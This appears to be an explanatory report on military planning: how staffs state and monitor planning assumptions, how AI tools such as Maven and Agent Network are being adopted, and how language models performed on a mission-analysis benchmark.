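# Human-machine teaming in military planning: monitoring assumptions, re-evaluating plans and dividing judgement between commanders and AI

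## How a military staff plans, and where AI is now used

In human-machine teaming, people and software each do part of a task and respond to each other. In military planning, the people are a commander and a staff, the officers who gather information, prepare plans and advise the commander. The software now includes AI systems that search intelligence reports, draft documents and propose options. During 2025 and 2026, both the United States and NATO brought such systems into working headquarters.

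Every military plan depends on things the staff cannot confirm, such as a port staying open, a neighbouring state letting aircraft cross, or the enemy needing a week to react. These are called planning assumptions, and the staff treats them as true so that planning can continue. Assumptions often fail after the commander has signed the plan, and a headquarters that notices late keeps following instructions written for a situation that no longer exists. Software might help it notice sooner, but that depends on how the staff makes a plan, where the assumptions enter and who has the authority to change course.

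### From mission to order

American joint headquarters, which command units from more than one service, plan under Joint Publication 5-0, the keystone document in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*. Army headquarters use a similar procedure, the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023) writes in *Military Decision-Making Process* that staffs need not fear it, but need time and training to become expert in it. Both procedures have seven steps, as does the NATO version in *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which replaced the previous edition in June.

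Planning begins when a higher headquarters sends a mission, or a warning that one is coming. The staff works out how much time it has and gathers the intelligence and assessments that already exist. The commander gives initial guidance, and a warning order goes to subordinate units so they can start preparing. NATO advises a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time to reach its own decision, because the units below it also have to plan. US Army staffs follow the same rule.

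In the next step, mission analysis, the staff states the problem, tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks. The reasoning is quite mechanical at its best. In an example from the NATO doctrine, the staff starts with the fact that the existing seaports can handle only limited traffic. It deduces that heavy forces cannot deploy through them quickly, and concludes that some units must go ahead to enlarge the ports, that someone must settle port use with the host nation, and that the plan needs alternatives ready. Where the staff has no fact to start from, it writes an assumption. The commander takes part in person, approves the results and issues the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions that count as success.

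The staff then develops several courses of action, which are possible ways of carrying out the mission, in enough detail to compare them. NATO staffs check that each is feasible, acceptable in the losses and resources it would involve, complete, suited to the mission and sufficiently different from the others. They revise or drop any that fail. If the situation is urgent enough, the commander can tell them to develop only one.

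The staff next analyses the courses of action, usually through a war game. One group of officers plays the friendly force and another plays the enemy, in cycles of action, reaction and counter-action. Ideally, each course of action is tested against both the enemy's most likely move and its most dangerous one. According to NATO, a war game exposes risks and opportunities but neither validates a course of action nor rules one out. The staff then compares the remaining courses of action against criteria the commander chose earlier, and recommends one.

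The commander decides, and can accept a course of action as it is, change it, combine it with another or tell the staff to develop a new one. Under NATO doctrine, the commander should explain the choice, including which risks the force will accept. The staff then writes the order. In the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staffs, this final step covers "orders production, dissemination and transition". Transition is the handover from the officers who wrote the plan to those who will carry it out.

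Execution and assessment fall outside the seven steps. Army doctrine places them in a larger cycle of planning, preparing, executing and assessing, with assessment continuing throughout. NATO has similarly added an "operations process" to *AJP-3*, its doctrine for conducting operations. The commander and staff are supposed to keep revising the plan, and to start planning again if the mission or the planning assumptions change significantly.

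NATO planning differs from American planning mainly in who owns the forces. A NATO commander lists the units and capabilities required, and member nations decide what to contribute and under what restrictions. A higher authority must also approve the commander's concept before the staff can finish the detailed plan. In offensive cyber operations, an extreme case, allies supply the effects voluntarily, so the planner does not know beforehand what will be available. A NATO plan is therefore likely to contain more assumptions about what allies will do than an American plan for American forces.

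### What the commander does and what the staff does

Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *The Machine Staff* that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the data needed to understand what is possible. Each section holds part of the information and passes its judgement up to the commander, who sets the direction and accepts the risk. A logistics officer may calculate that a faster advance leaves one day of fuel in reserve, but the commander decides whether that is enough and answers for the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issue joint doctrine as official advice, but they treat the commander's judgement as "paramount in all situations". People still disagree about how much of that judgement software could ever take on.

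Four terms describe the traffic between the two sides.

A running estimate is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of its area. The supply section's estimate might show four days of fuel on hand, a convoy due tomorrow, and the section's view that the force should not advance until the convoy arrives. Richards and Arrington call the running estimate the basic unit of staff work.

A NATO example shows how the other terms fit together. A task force depends on a main supply base, and its commander may have to move to an alternate one.

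- A critical information requirement is information the commander has said is needed for a particular decision. In this case the commander needs to know whether the threat of ground attack has degraded the main base for more than two weeks, whether the alternate base can receive forces, and whether the host nation's troops are ready to guard it. The staff can propose such requirements, but only the commander can approve them.
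- A decision point is a time or event at which the commander must choose between ways of continuing. Here it arrives when the reports on both bases meet the stated conditions. NATO suggests that staffs record the earliest and latest time for each such decision.
- A branch plan is an alternative prepared in advance for use if a stated condition arises. The worked-out move to the alternate base is one.

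NATO doctrine allows staffs to tie decision points to assumptions, and it calls for branch planning whenever an assumption proves false. So a procedure for responding to a failed assumption already exists, but staffs lack an equally strong way to detect the failure.

### Why a written plan goes stale

A plan fixes many dependencies on the day the commander signs it, but later reports arrive at different desks. Suppose engineers report that a bridge will now bear only light vehicles. The engineer section updates its running estimate, but the movement timetable, in a different annex, still has tanks crossing that bridge. The staff will catch the conflict only if an officer remembers both the report and the timetable, and that officer may be asleep or busy with the next order from higher headquarters.

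More data makes this worse, because each new report must be checked against the same document. Richards and Arrington describe intelligence that changes hourly while new decisions keep arriving. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a conference that staffs are "drowning with data" yet "starving for wisdom and strategic insight" (AFCEA, 2026). David runs a programme that offers the remedy, so his claim deserves some caution. But Richards and Arrington also cite an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, which suggests that the problem is reconciling information, not collecting it.

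### Three kinds of software

Vendors sell very different products as AI for planning. The bridge helps to separate them.

**Planners and monitors that use an explicit model of the plan** store its tasks, timings and resources, and the conditions each task needs, as structured data. A planner searches for a sequence of tasks that reaches the goal without breaking a condition. A plan monitor compares incoming reports with what the plan requires and warns of differences. Its model would include the tanks' crossing on Thursday and the load the bridge must bear. When the engineers report that the bridge can bear less than that, the monitor detects the mismatch and can follow the links to every later task that depends on the crossing. Someone must enter the plan in this form and keep it current, and the monitor will miss anything that nobody modelled.

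**Simulations.** A simulation runs a plan forward under stated conditions, often many times. It could estimate how late the tanks would arrive if they had to take the northern road. A person or another program has to enter the information that the bridge has weakened, because the simulation cannot detect it. NATO treats simulation as support for war-gaming and warns that the models simplify reality, so their results are only as good as the factors put into them.

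**Large language models and AI agents.** A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read and write documents and follow instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools and data sources. Such systems can use the engineers' report and the movement annex as officers wrote them, with no modelling beforehand, which is a large practical advantage. But the link between the bridge and the timetable is recorded only in prose, so the system has to infer it each time and can miss it or report a link that does not exist.

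A current example is COA-GPT, a program for generating and comparing courses of action that the Army Research Laboratory still calls a testbed. The laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the program's aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds. Soldiers worked with it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. Leaders can convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, because communicating intent to machines across a dispersed team has proved a hard scientific problem.

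Developers can combine the three, for example in an agent that queries a structured plan, starts a simulation and writes up the result. A headquarters therefore learns little about a product from the label "AI-enabled". It is more useful to ask the supplier whether the plan's dependencies are recorded anywhere in a form that software can check.

### What is in service in late 2026

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, released an AI Acceleration Strategy on 12 January 2026. In May, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that Operation Epic Fury, a US combat operation, was proving the power of "AI-enabled, data-centric warfighting", and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley, 2026). His testimony is good evidence that American forces use AI in real operations, but it covers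 warfighting as a whole and does not measure what AI contributed to planning.

GenAI.mil is the broadest of the American systems. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) describes it as the official AI platform for the entire department, and moved its policy search tool there in June. In August the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, which Richards and Arrington see as bringing leading models to document-heavy planning and logistics work. People clearly use the platform, since the Army Research Laboratory credits it in the caption to the illustration for its COA-GPT article. A planner can put a draft order into GenAI.mil and ask for objections, but it is a general-purpose service, so the staff must supply any planning method.

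Agent Network is closer to operations. The department unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, as a way for human-supervised agents to support operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making. The official announcement, Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, emphasises targeting and decision-making. Agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, and the software builds on work by Palantir and Lumbra. The lead office became the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

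The department announced all of those functions but gave no test results at the launch. It promised "rigorous testing" during development and fielding. Later commentary can make the functions sound more proven. Richards and Arrington write in the present tense that the network scans systems and produces options within seconds, but they cite the launch announcement for the speed.

Thunderforge is older and more directly aimed at planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 with a prototype contract for Scale AI. The unit wanted to combine large language models, simulation and war games run by AI agents in one tool, to be used first by the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The project's backers expected it to make planning much faster, but a prototype contract and a list of intended functions are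 weak evidence that it works.

NATO's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, has the fullest public record. American regional commands were already using the software heavily to share and analyse planning data when NATO bought its own version, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO's large headquarters exercises, calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. It connects command systems across NATO and can run models from several companies, including Mistral and Meta. Colonel David says more than 50 applications built on it were deployed during 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

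NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and gained security accreditation for the classified network. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people have used it at the Joint Warfare Centre. NATO has therefore shown that the system runs, is secure enough for classified work and has users, but it has shown much less about the system's use in planning. The centre's commander singled out two functions from the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, automated scripting and automated responses by the opposing force. Both help the people who run an exercise more than the staff who plan an operation. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley,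 deputy commander of one of the headquarters about to receive Maven, told Janes (2026) that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

No public source describes any of the four as monitoring planning assumptions. The launch announcement for Agent Network and NATO's account of Maven's June milestone do not mention assumptions. Thunderforge is the least certain case, since its main public description dates from 2025 and the tool may have changed. Armed forces also have good reason to keep some functions secret. The closest publicly documented function is Agent Network's continuous scanning, which would supply a plan monitor with reports. The monitor would still need the staff to record what the plan requires those reports to show.

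## Stating the assumptions a plan depends on

During mission analysis, a staff lists as planning assumptions some of the things its plan depends on. It doesn't write down others because every officer in the room already believes them.

### Facts, assumptions and the tests for keeping one

American joint doctrine defines a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified position of a friendly unit. An assumption takes the place of a fact the staff lacks, and it can concern the present or the future. *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall, 2011), an article by a retired Army National Guard brigadier general, quotes these definitions from the 2006 edition of Joint Publication 5-0.

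Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planners, adds that facts describe the present and belong in a briefing only if the commander does not already know them. For example, the existence of a status of forces agreement with a country is a fact, but planners can only assume that the country will still honour it next month, however friendly the relationship.

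Joint Publication 5-0 requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. Requiring realism stops a staff from simply assuming that a problem will be solved, for instance by supposing that extra ships will arrive. The staff can also keep the list short by dropping any assumption that makes no difference to the plan. A subordinate headquarters treats the assumptions it receives from above as true, but should challenge any that look unrealistic.

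If software is going to monitor an assumption, the assumption must also be worded so that a later report could confirm or deny it. "The host nation will be supportive" is too vague for this, but a report could confirm or deny that "the host government will let evacuation ships berth until the end of Day 7".

### An evacuation through one port

In a fictional example, a task force has to evacuate 6,000 civilians by sea from a country where a ceasefire has paused a civil war. The civilians assemble inland, travel along one road to one port, and board ships there. The port can load 600 people a day, so the evacuation takes ten days, from Day 1 to Day 10. The staff has recorded four assumptions.

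| Assumption | Source | Owner | If it fails | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The port stays usable and loads 600 people a day | Harbour survey | Logistics section | Nobody sails, and each lost day leaves 600 more people waiting | End of Day 3, when the next survey is due |
| The host government consents to the ships and troops | Foreign ministry's letter to the embassy | Political adviser | The force must leave, or stay without permission, which is a decision for governments | End of Day 7, when the letter lapses |
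| The road to the port stays open | Engineer reconnaissance | Engineer section | Ships wait half empty while civilians are stranded inland | End of Day 1, then daily |
| The ceasefire holds | Ceasefire agreement, and direction from higher headquarters | Intelligence section | The escorts and port guards are too few for an evacuation under fire | End of Day 10, when the agreement runs out |

The expiry date is the last day the staff may rely on the assumption without fresh evidence, which the owner has to find. Both columns make it easier to see problems than a plain list would. When the ministry's letter lapses, 4,200 people will have left and 1,800 will still be waiting, so the political adviser needs to get an extension before then. The ceasefire agreement expires on the day the last ship sails, so losing one day of loading would leave 600 people in the country without its protection.

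### Managing assumptions after the order goes out

Marshall objected that doctrine treated assumptions as a matter for planners. Joint Publication 5-0 told staffs to try to resolve all assumptions before issuing the operation order, and a reader could easily infer that the work ended there. But commanders keep making decisions with incomplete information throughout an operation. According to Marshall, they respond by avoiding the decision, delaying it until they know more, or deciding on intuition. An intuitive decision rests on assumptions even if nobody states them, so the staff should write them down as soon as the commander has decided, and start preparing branch plans.

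Staffs use a decision support matrix to list the decisions they expect the commander to make and the information each one needs. According to Marshall, many of these matrices imply that the commander will wait for nearly perfect knowledge, and few, if any, record the risk of waiting. In the evacuation, a commander who stops the convoys until the road report is certain loses up to 600 places a day.

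Marshall also wanted to tie assumptions to critical information requirements. The doctrine gave the information needed to check an assumption as one example of such a requirement. Marshall argued that every such requirement exists to check an assumption, because every expected decision rests on one that the information will confirm or refute. That may be too sweeping, but it is still useful to ask which decision an assumption affects and which report would test it. If nobody can name both, the assumption is probably badly worded or unnecessary.

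Marshall worries most about unstated assumptions. He suggests looking for them in the commander's intent, the key tasks, the operating environment and the decision support matrix. In his worked example of an evacuation, he finds four: evacuees can reach the collection points, the planned safe haven will be available, the number of foreign nationals is known, and there will be enough ships and aircraft.

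Those apply almost unchanged to the fictional evacuation, but the four-row table omits most of them. It covers the road but not where the ships will land 600 people a day, and it doesn't list the figure of 6,000 evacuees as an assumption. If 7,200 people came to the assembly area, the evacuation would take twelve days, and the last two would fall after both the consent letter and the ceasefire had expired.

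To decide which assumptions deserve attention, Marshall has the staff give each one a colour rating for its probability, how critical it is, the risk to the operation, its sensitivity, the time available and how much remains unknown. Sensitivity measures how much the outcome changes if the assumption is slightly wrong. If the port loads 500 people a day instead of 600, the evacuation takes twelve days and 1,000 people are still waiting when the ceasefire ends. If the road can carry twice as many people as the port can load, it can lose half its capacity without delaying anyone. The port's loading rate therefore needs closer monitoring and a better branch plan than the road's capacity, even though the two would look equally important in a plain list.

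The ratings go into a matrix that links each assumption to its decision, its information requirements and its branch plan. Staff officers brief this matrix alongside the decision support matrix. Marshall's matrix has no column for an owner, which is a gap because ratings soon become outdated if nobody is responsible for updating them.

Marshall supports this with reasoning and history. The German war plan of 1914 assumed that Britain would stay out and that France would fall in six weeks, and both assumptions failed. Such cases show that bad assumptions can ruin plans, but not that planners would have caught them with a matrix. He expects the extra work to be small but does not measure it. He also advises planners to reconsider any assumption that seems extremely likely, because it may not be a valid assumption. This rule looks risky because a staff in a hurry could read it as permission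 to take its most confident beliefs off the list.

### RAND's method, step by step

Assumption-based planning was meant to catch those confident beliefs. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out the method in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report for the US Army. They had developed it at RAND, an American research institute, while helping the Army think about its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. The method starts from an existing plan and tests what that plan depends on.

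Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and they deliberately include assertions that nobody doubts. A statement such as "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" counts as an assumption because it rests on indirect measurement, even though it reads like a fact. They thought that judgements people had come to treat as facts offered "the greatest chance for serious disruption".

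Planners find a plan's assumptions by asking, for each choice in the plan, what must be true of the world for that choice to be right. The RAND team did this with a draft Army doctrine by reading the documents and interviewing the officers who wrote them. The team and the officers agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of which had been implicit.

Planners need to identify the assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change to the plan. The term comes from Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. The earlier report of the same title called such assumptions important.

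The test can give surprising answers. The draft doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies, and the Army had spent heavily on preparing to do so. But this assumption was not load-bearing, because the doctrine would have stayed the same if the Army fought alone. The doctrine made little sense unless American long-range weapons would be effective, so that assumption was load-bearing. The report prints a sample of nine assumptions, and its authors thought only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing.

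An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false during the period the plan covers. Planners tend to ask what will happen, when they should ask what could happen. To encourage this, the RAND team asked 16 officers and analysts to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the Army should now be for. Their questions revealed which changes they thought possible. The team matched those changes to the assumptions and took four pairs to a three-day workshop.

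The evacuation plan depends on all four assumptions, and each could fail within ten days. A national election next spring could also end the host government's consent, but the staff can ignore it because it falls outside that period.

A **signpost** is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake, and somebody has to watch for it. Clear signposts are harder to find for political assumptions than for technical ones. The workshop considered a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and could not find any single event that would prove this had happened. The ceasefire presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, though artillery moving within range of the port would be a much stronger sign that it was failing than one exchange of rifle fire. Software can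 monitor signposts only after someone has turned them into data feeds.

**Shaping actions** are steps planners prepare to keep an assumption true, or occasionally to make it fail when failure would help. The political adviser can ask for a longer consent letter now, and engineers can station a repair crew on the road.

**Hedging actions** prepare the force for the failure of an assumption when it could not prevent that failure. Dewar distinguishes them from shaping actions with the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. Hedging takes more work because planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed, plan for that situation, and then identify the steps they would need to have taken beforehand. For the evacuation, surveying a second port is an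 obvious hedging action.

No staff can take every precaution at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a short test of urgency.

- If the staff expects some warning that the assumption is failing, will it come early enough for the action to take effect? If so, the action can wait for the warning.
- If there will be no warning, can the force complete the action quickly once the assumption has failed? If so, it can wait for the failure.
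- Otherwise the staff should consider acting now.

A mine could close the harbour overnight and a second port would take days to open, so the survey should not wait. But a hedging action can undermine a shaping action. The report's example is a person facing a wild animal. The person should stand firm and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. If the task force openly moves ships to a second port, the parties to the ceasefire may conclude that it expects fighting.

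Assumptions can also fail together. With *M* ways for assumptions to fail, there are 2^*M* − 1 combinations, so four assumptions that can each fail in one way give 15. Dewar and colleagues recommend examining each failure by itself and adding a combination only if it clearly matters. In the evacuation, the combination of renewed fighting and a closed road matters, because the fighting would probably close the road.

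There is little evidence that this method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues, who developed it, wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, and that the general test was whether planners found it useful. Dewar reports that planners in the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines had used it by 2002, and that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. These reports give some reason to think the method reveals assumptions that planners have missed, but they come from its developers and do not establish that fewer plans failed.

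Dewar and colleagues thought the method worked best near the top of an organisation and for plans that look far into the future. A ten-day evacuation meets neither condition, and a small headquarters has no time for questionnaires and three-day workshops. Its staff can still ask, for every line in the plan, what would change if the line were false and who would notice. Dewar also suggests a quick check, which is to show the list to somebody new and say that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. People like to add what seems obvious to them, and some of the most critical assumptions come to light that way.

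### How much a language model finds

A language model might seem well suited to be that newcomer, since it can read the whole file in minutes. The best evidence on whether it can do the job comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), which gave twenty models the documents for a mission analysis and checked what their briefs contained.

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real countries with real geography. Each came as a packet of ten to twelve documents, including intelligence summaries, orders and legal annexes, with some deliberate gaps and contradictions. Every model received the same instructions, which named twelve parts of a mission analysis, and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words. The briefs were checked against yes-or-no items rather than a model answer. The experts had written 1,257 of these items in advance, between 74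 and 170 for each crisis.

Most items are things a good brief should contain, and the other 157 are specific mistakes it should avoid. In one crisis, for example, the intelligence summary attributes an action to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief loses points if it treats the attribution as confirmed.

The items carry different weights. A critically important point earns 9, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2, while a mistake costs 5 or 9. The weighted score is:

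(points for requirements met − penalties for mistakes made) ÷ points for all requirements

A perfect brief scores 1. If three items were worth 9, 5 and 2 points, a brief that earned them all but also made a 9-point mistake would score (16 − 9) ÷ 16, or about 0.44. The headline percentages are simply the share of all items a model got right, counting an avoided mistake as right.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of items right and had a weighted score of 0.57. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 came next, but ten crises are too few to distinguish models ranked next to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked lower partly because its provider's content filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs, including all those for one crisis. A headquarters would want to check for this kind of filtering before an emergency.

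Taken together, sixteen of the models met 72% of the positive items on constraints, which the documents usually state, and 66% of those on the higher headquarters' mission and intent. They met 42% of the positive items on assumptions, 38% on decision points and 31% on critical information requirements. The models were therefore weak on the parts of mission analysis that a plan monitor would need most.

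They also did worse the more they had to infer. They met 58% of positive items when one document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to work out a judgement that no document stated.

The models failed mostly by leaving things out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failed positive items by keywords in the grader's explanations. They classed 60% as omissions and could not classify 28%, so omissions made up about five in six of the failures they could sort. One packet named seven partner governments in a table. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that passage three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners", and an officer checking its citations would have found nothing wrong.

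Errors of commission were less common, but on the items about known facts, models still made the listed mistake 44% of the time. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as established, which erases the distinction between fact and assumption that everything else depends on.

The word limit accounts for some of the missing material. Without the limit, the models' weighted scores rose by about 0.10 on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.70. But information requirements and decision points also scored lowest in the briefs that never reached the limit, so lack of space does not explain why those subjects were weak.

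The grading deserves some caution because a language model, GPT-5.6, marked every brief against the experts' items without seeing the packets. To check it, four qualified planners independently marked the same 190 items. They split evenly on 26, and on the other 164 the model agreed with the majority 78% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.54 between the model and the majority, and averaged 0.43 between pairs of planners.

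The automated grader was about as reliable as an additional planner, but planners often disagreed about whether a brief had met a requirement. The 78% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the grader as the best of five candidates on that same sample. Agreement was weakest on the most serious mistakes, with a kappa of 0.21. The ranking of models is more reliable, since a second grader from another company produced nearly the same order.

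The largest gap is that no human staff wrote a brief for comparison, which the researchers say would take a planning team a week or more. Nobody can tell, therefore, whether 42% on assumptions is better or worse than a human staff would manage. Several experts compiled the list at leisure, so it is a demanding standard, and a good human team limited to 3,000 words would surely miss some of it too.

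Three of the four authors, including the first two, work for Scale AI, which sells planning software and won the Thunderforge contract. The benchmark did not test a Scale product, but the company could gain from a finding that ordinary models need help with planning. The researchers have released the packets, items, briefs and individual verdicts, so others can check the work.

Proofreading will not reveal an omission, which is the main practical difficulty for a staff. The evacuation staff could ask a model to draft the assumptions, but it should first build its own list by working backwards from the decisions the commander will face, and then compare the two. Asking the model more than once may also help. Claude Opus 5 wrote three briefs on the crisis with the seven governments, and one of the others named all seven.

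### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

A staff and a model can also miss the same assumption. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a US Army exercise on 1 July 2025 in which strategists on their basic course had to propose an American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Donovan, Scale AI's planning software. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or the model's output. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it had faded from the news.

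Wilcox and Metcalf argue from this that language models can extend patterns from past data but cannot reason abductively, by which they mean thinking of a possibility that no precedent suggests. Because war keeps producing situations without precedent, they think models will fail when commanders most need them.

The exercise does not support that claim. People have written at length about Taiwan's role in a crisis between the United States and China, so a system trained on past text ought to make the connection. A lack of precedent therefore does not explain why the model missed it. The students missed Taiwan too, so missing it does not show an inability to reason abductively. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report what the students typed, so the model may only have answered a narrow question about a cyber-attack.

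The software was also old. They identify the model inside Donovan during the July wargame as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. They call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential" but still treat the limitation as built into the technology.

MA-Bench gives more direct evidence. Models met a third of the items that required inference, and they would have met almost none if they could not go beyond what the documents state. Those items had some basis in the packet, though, whereas nothing in the July scenario pointed to Taiwan. The exercise would be easy to repeat with current models, asking them which countries or interests the proposal had overlooked.

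The anecdote does support the narrower warning that a model given the same scenario as the staff, and asked the questions they think of, may share their blind spot. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to bring in outsiders to look for changes that could break a plan, because insiders know the organisation's assumptions too well to doubt them. For the evacuation, that could mean giving a second model, or an officer from another headquarters, only the mission and a map, and asking what would have to be true for 6,000 people to leave safely.

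## Turning assumptions into indicators that software can watch

An indicator is an observable sign that an assumption is holding or failing. Incoming reports will contain details, such as the pier loading 410 people yesterday or a berth silting up, but not the conclusion that the port is no longer usable for the evacuation. Somebody has to know that these details matter to the plan. Before software can watch an assumption, the staff has to choose its indicators and decide who should hear about a change.

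### The port, worked through

The staff first links the assumption about the port to the actions that depend on it. Ships berth there on each of the ten days, and convoys leave the assembly area in time to meet them. These links show who needs a warning and how early. A ship two days away can change course, but a convoy already on the road has to wait or turn round.

Next the staff identifies signs that the port is failing, and preferably signs that it is about to fail. A drop in the number of people boarding is the most direct sign, but it comes late. A second port would take days to open, so the staff also needs earlier signs, such as a berth becoming too shallow or firing near the channel. For each indicator, the staff then specifies a source, a reporting interval, a threshold, who receives the report and which decision it informs.

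| Indicator | Source and interval | Threshold for a warning | Who receives it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People loaded so far | Embarkation officer's count, noon and evening | 150 or more behind schedule | Logistics watch officer | Whether to hold the convoys |
| Depth at the berths | Harbour survey, next due at the end of Day 3 | Less than the deepest ship needs | Head of the logistics section | Whether to open the second port |
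| Berths in service | Harbour master's notice, every six hours | Any berth closed | Logistics watch officer | Whether to retime ship arrivals |
| Mines or firing near the channel | Escort ships, at once and every six hours | One sighting by a ship's own crew | Operations watch officer | Whether to stop sailings |

The reporting interval limits how long headquarters can act on outdated information. If reports come from the pier once a day and the port closes just after one, the convoys could deliver 600 people to a closed port before headquarters learns of the closure. Reporting twice a day cuts that to about 300.

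The loading count needs a tight threshold because the plan has no slack. The port can load at most 600 people a day, so the force cannot make up any shortfall. If the count is 150 short on Day 2, 150 people will still be waiting when the ceasefire agreement runs out at the end of Day 10. In principle, even one missing passenger should trigger a warning, but a threshold that strict would produce too many false alarms.

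The staff can drop any indicator for which it cannot fill in the last column.

### Deriving indicators from the plan's own logic

A staff can write such a table by hand for four assumptions, but not for every dependency in a large plan. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998), the planning program wrote the list itself. A program cannot observe everything, so this one monitored only the facts that had influenced its decisions. Whenever it chose an action, it recorded the reasons and set a monitor on each one.

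Some of those reasons are preconditions, which must be true before an action can start, such as a berth being deep enough for a ship. Researchers had been monitoring preconditions since the early 1970s. Veloso and her colleagues also monitored the reasons for rejecting alternatives. Suppose the evacuation planners chose the first port partly because nobody had surveyed the second. A monitor on preconditions alone would not report a favourable survey of the second port, because no action in the plan depends on that port. A rationale-based monitor would report it, because the planners might now choose differently.

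The program also separated conditions it could plan to achieve, such as getting a truck to the right depot, from those outside its control, such as clear weather for landing a helicopter. If a condition outside its control failed, the program had to look for another action. The host government's consent is also a condition outside the planner's control.

Another kind of monitor tracked every member of a set. In a simple military test, the goal was to make a river impassable by destroying every crossing that troops could use. When a new crossing appeared, the program added its destruction to the plan, and when a crossing went out of use, the program dropped the work planned for it. The evacuation plan has to move every civilian at the assembly area, so the same kind of monitor would track how many there are and trigger if 7,200 people registered instead of 6,000.

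Veloso and colleagues tested monitoring during planning on artificial problems with solutions of up to 30 steps. Partway through planning, they changed a fact so that a shorter solution became available. The program with monitors finished sooner than the one without, though it saved less time when the change came later. In another test, they removed a condition that the plan needed. The program without monitors produced a faulty plan, while the one with monitors switched to a valid alternative.

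These results show that the mechanism works when the experimenters supply a relevant change as a clear true-or-false fact. All the changes came during planning, not execution, and observing them took almost no effort. The researchers did not settle how a program should decide whether to respond when a monitor fires.

*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* makes two objections to watching every precondition and replanning as soon as one fails. The failure may be temporary, like a traffic jam on a road the traveller will not reach for hours, and monitoring takes time or other resources. Both objections apply at the port. If a berth closes for repairs on Day 2, that affects the ships due on Day 2 but probably not those due on Day 8, so an indicator needs a date range in which it matters. A survey boat working alongside the pier may also delay loading.

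### Earlier military systems

SRI International, a Californian research institute, built the most complete early example for planning air campaigns, with money from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Myers (2000), in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, describes this Continuous Planning and Execution Framework. Each of its monitors paired an event with a response, and there were three main kinds:

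- Failure monitors responded when part of the plan went wrong, for instance when a set of critical targets survived an attack.
- Knowledge monitors checked whether information needed for a decision had arrived, such as a weather update before the choice of aircraft.
- Assumption monitors responded when a report contradicted something the plan rested on. Myers valued them because they could expose a problem before execution reached it.

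The framework could extract assumption monitors from a finished plan automatically. It worked from the broad objectives down to individual missions, collecting the conditions that each step required. It then discarded conditions that could not change, such as geography, and those that an earlier step in the plan would bring about. A model of the subject, written beforehand, removed conditions whose failure would not matter and supplied a response for the rest. For the evacuation, this procedure would keep the depth of the berths but discard the presence of civilians at the pier, because the convoys are supposed to bring them there.

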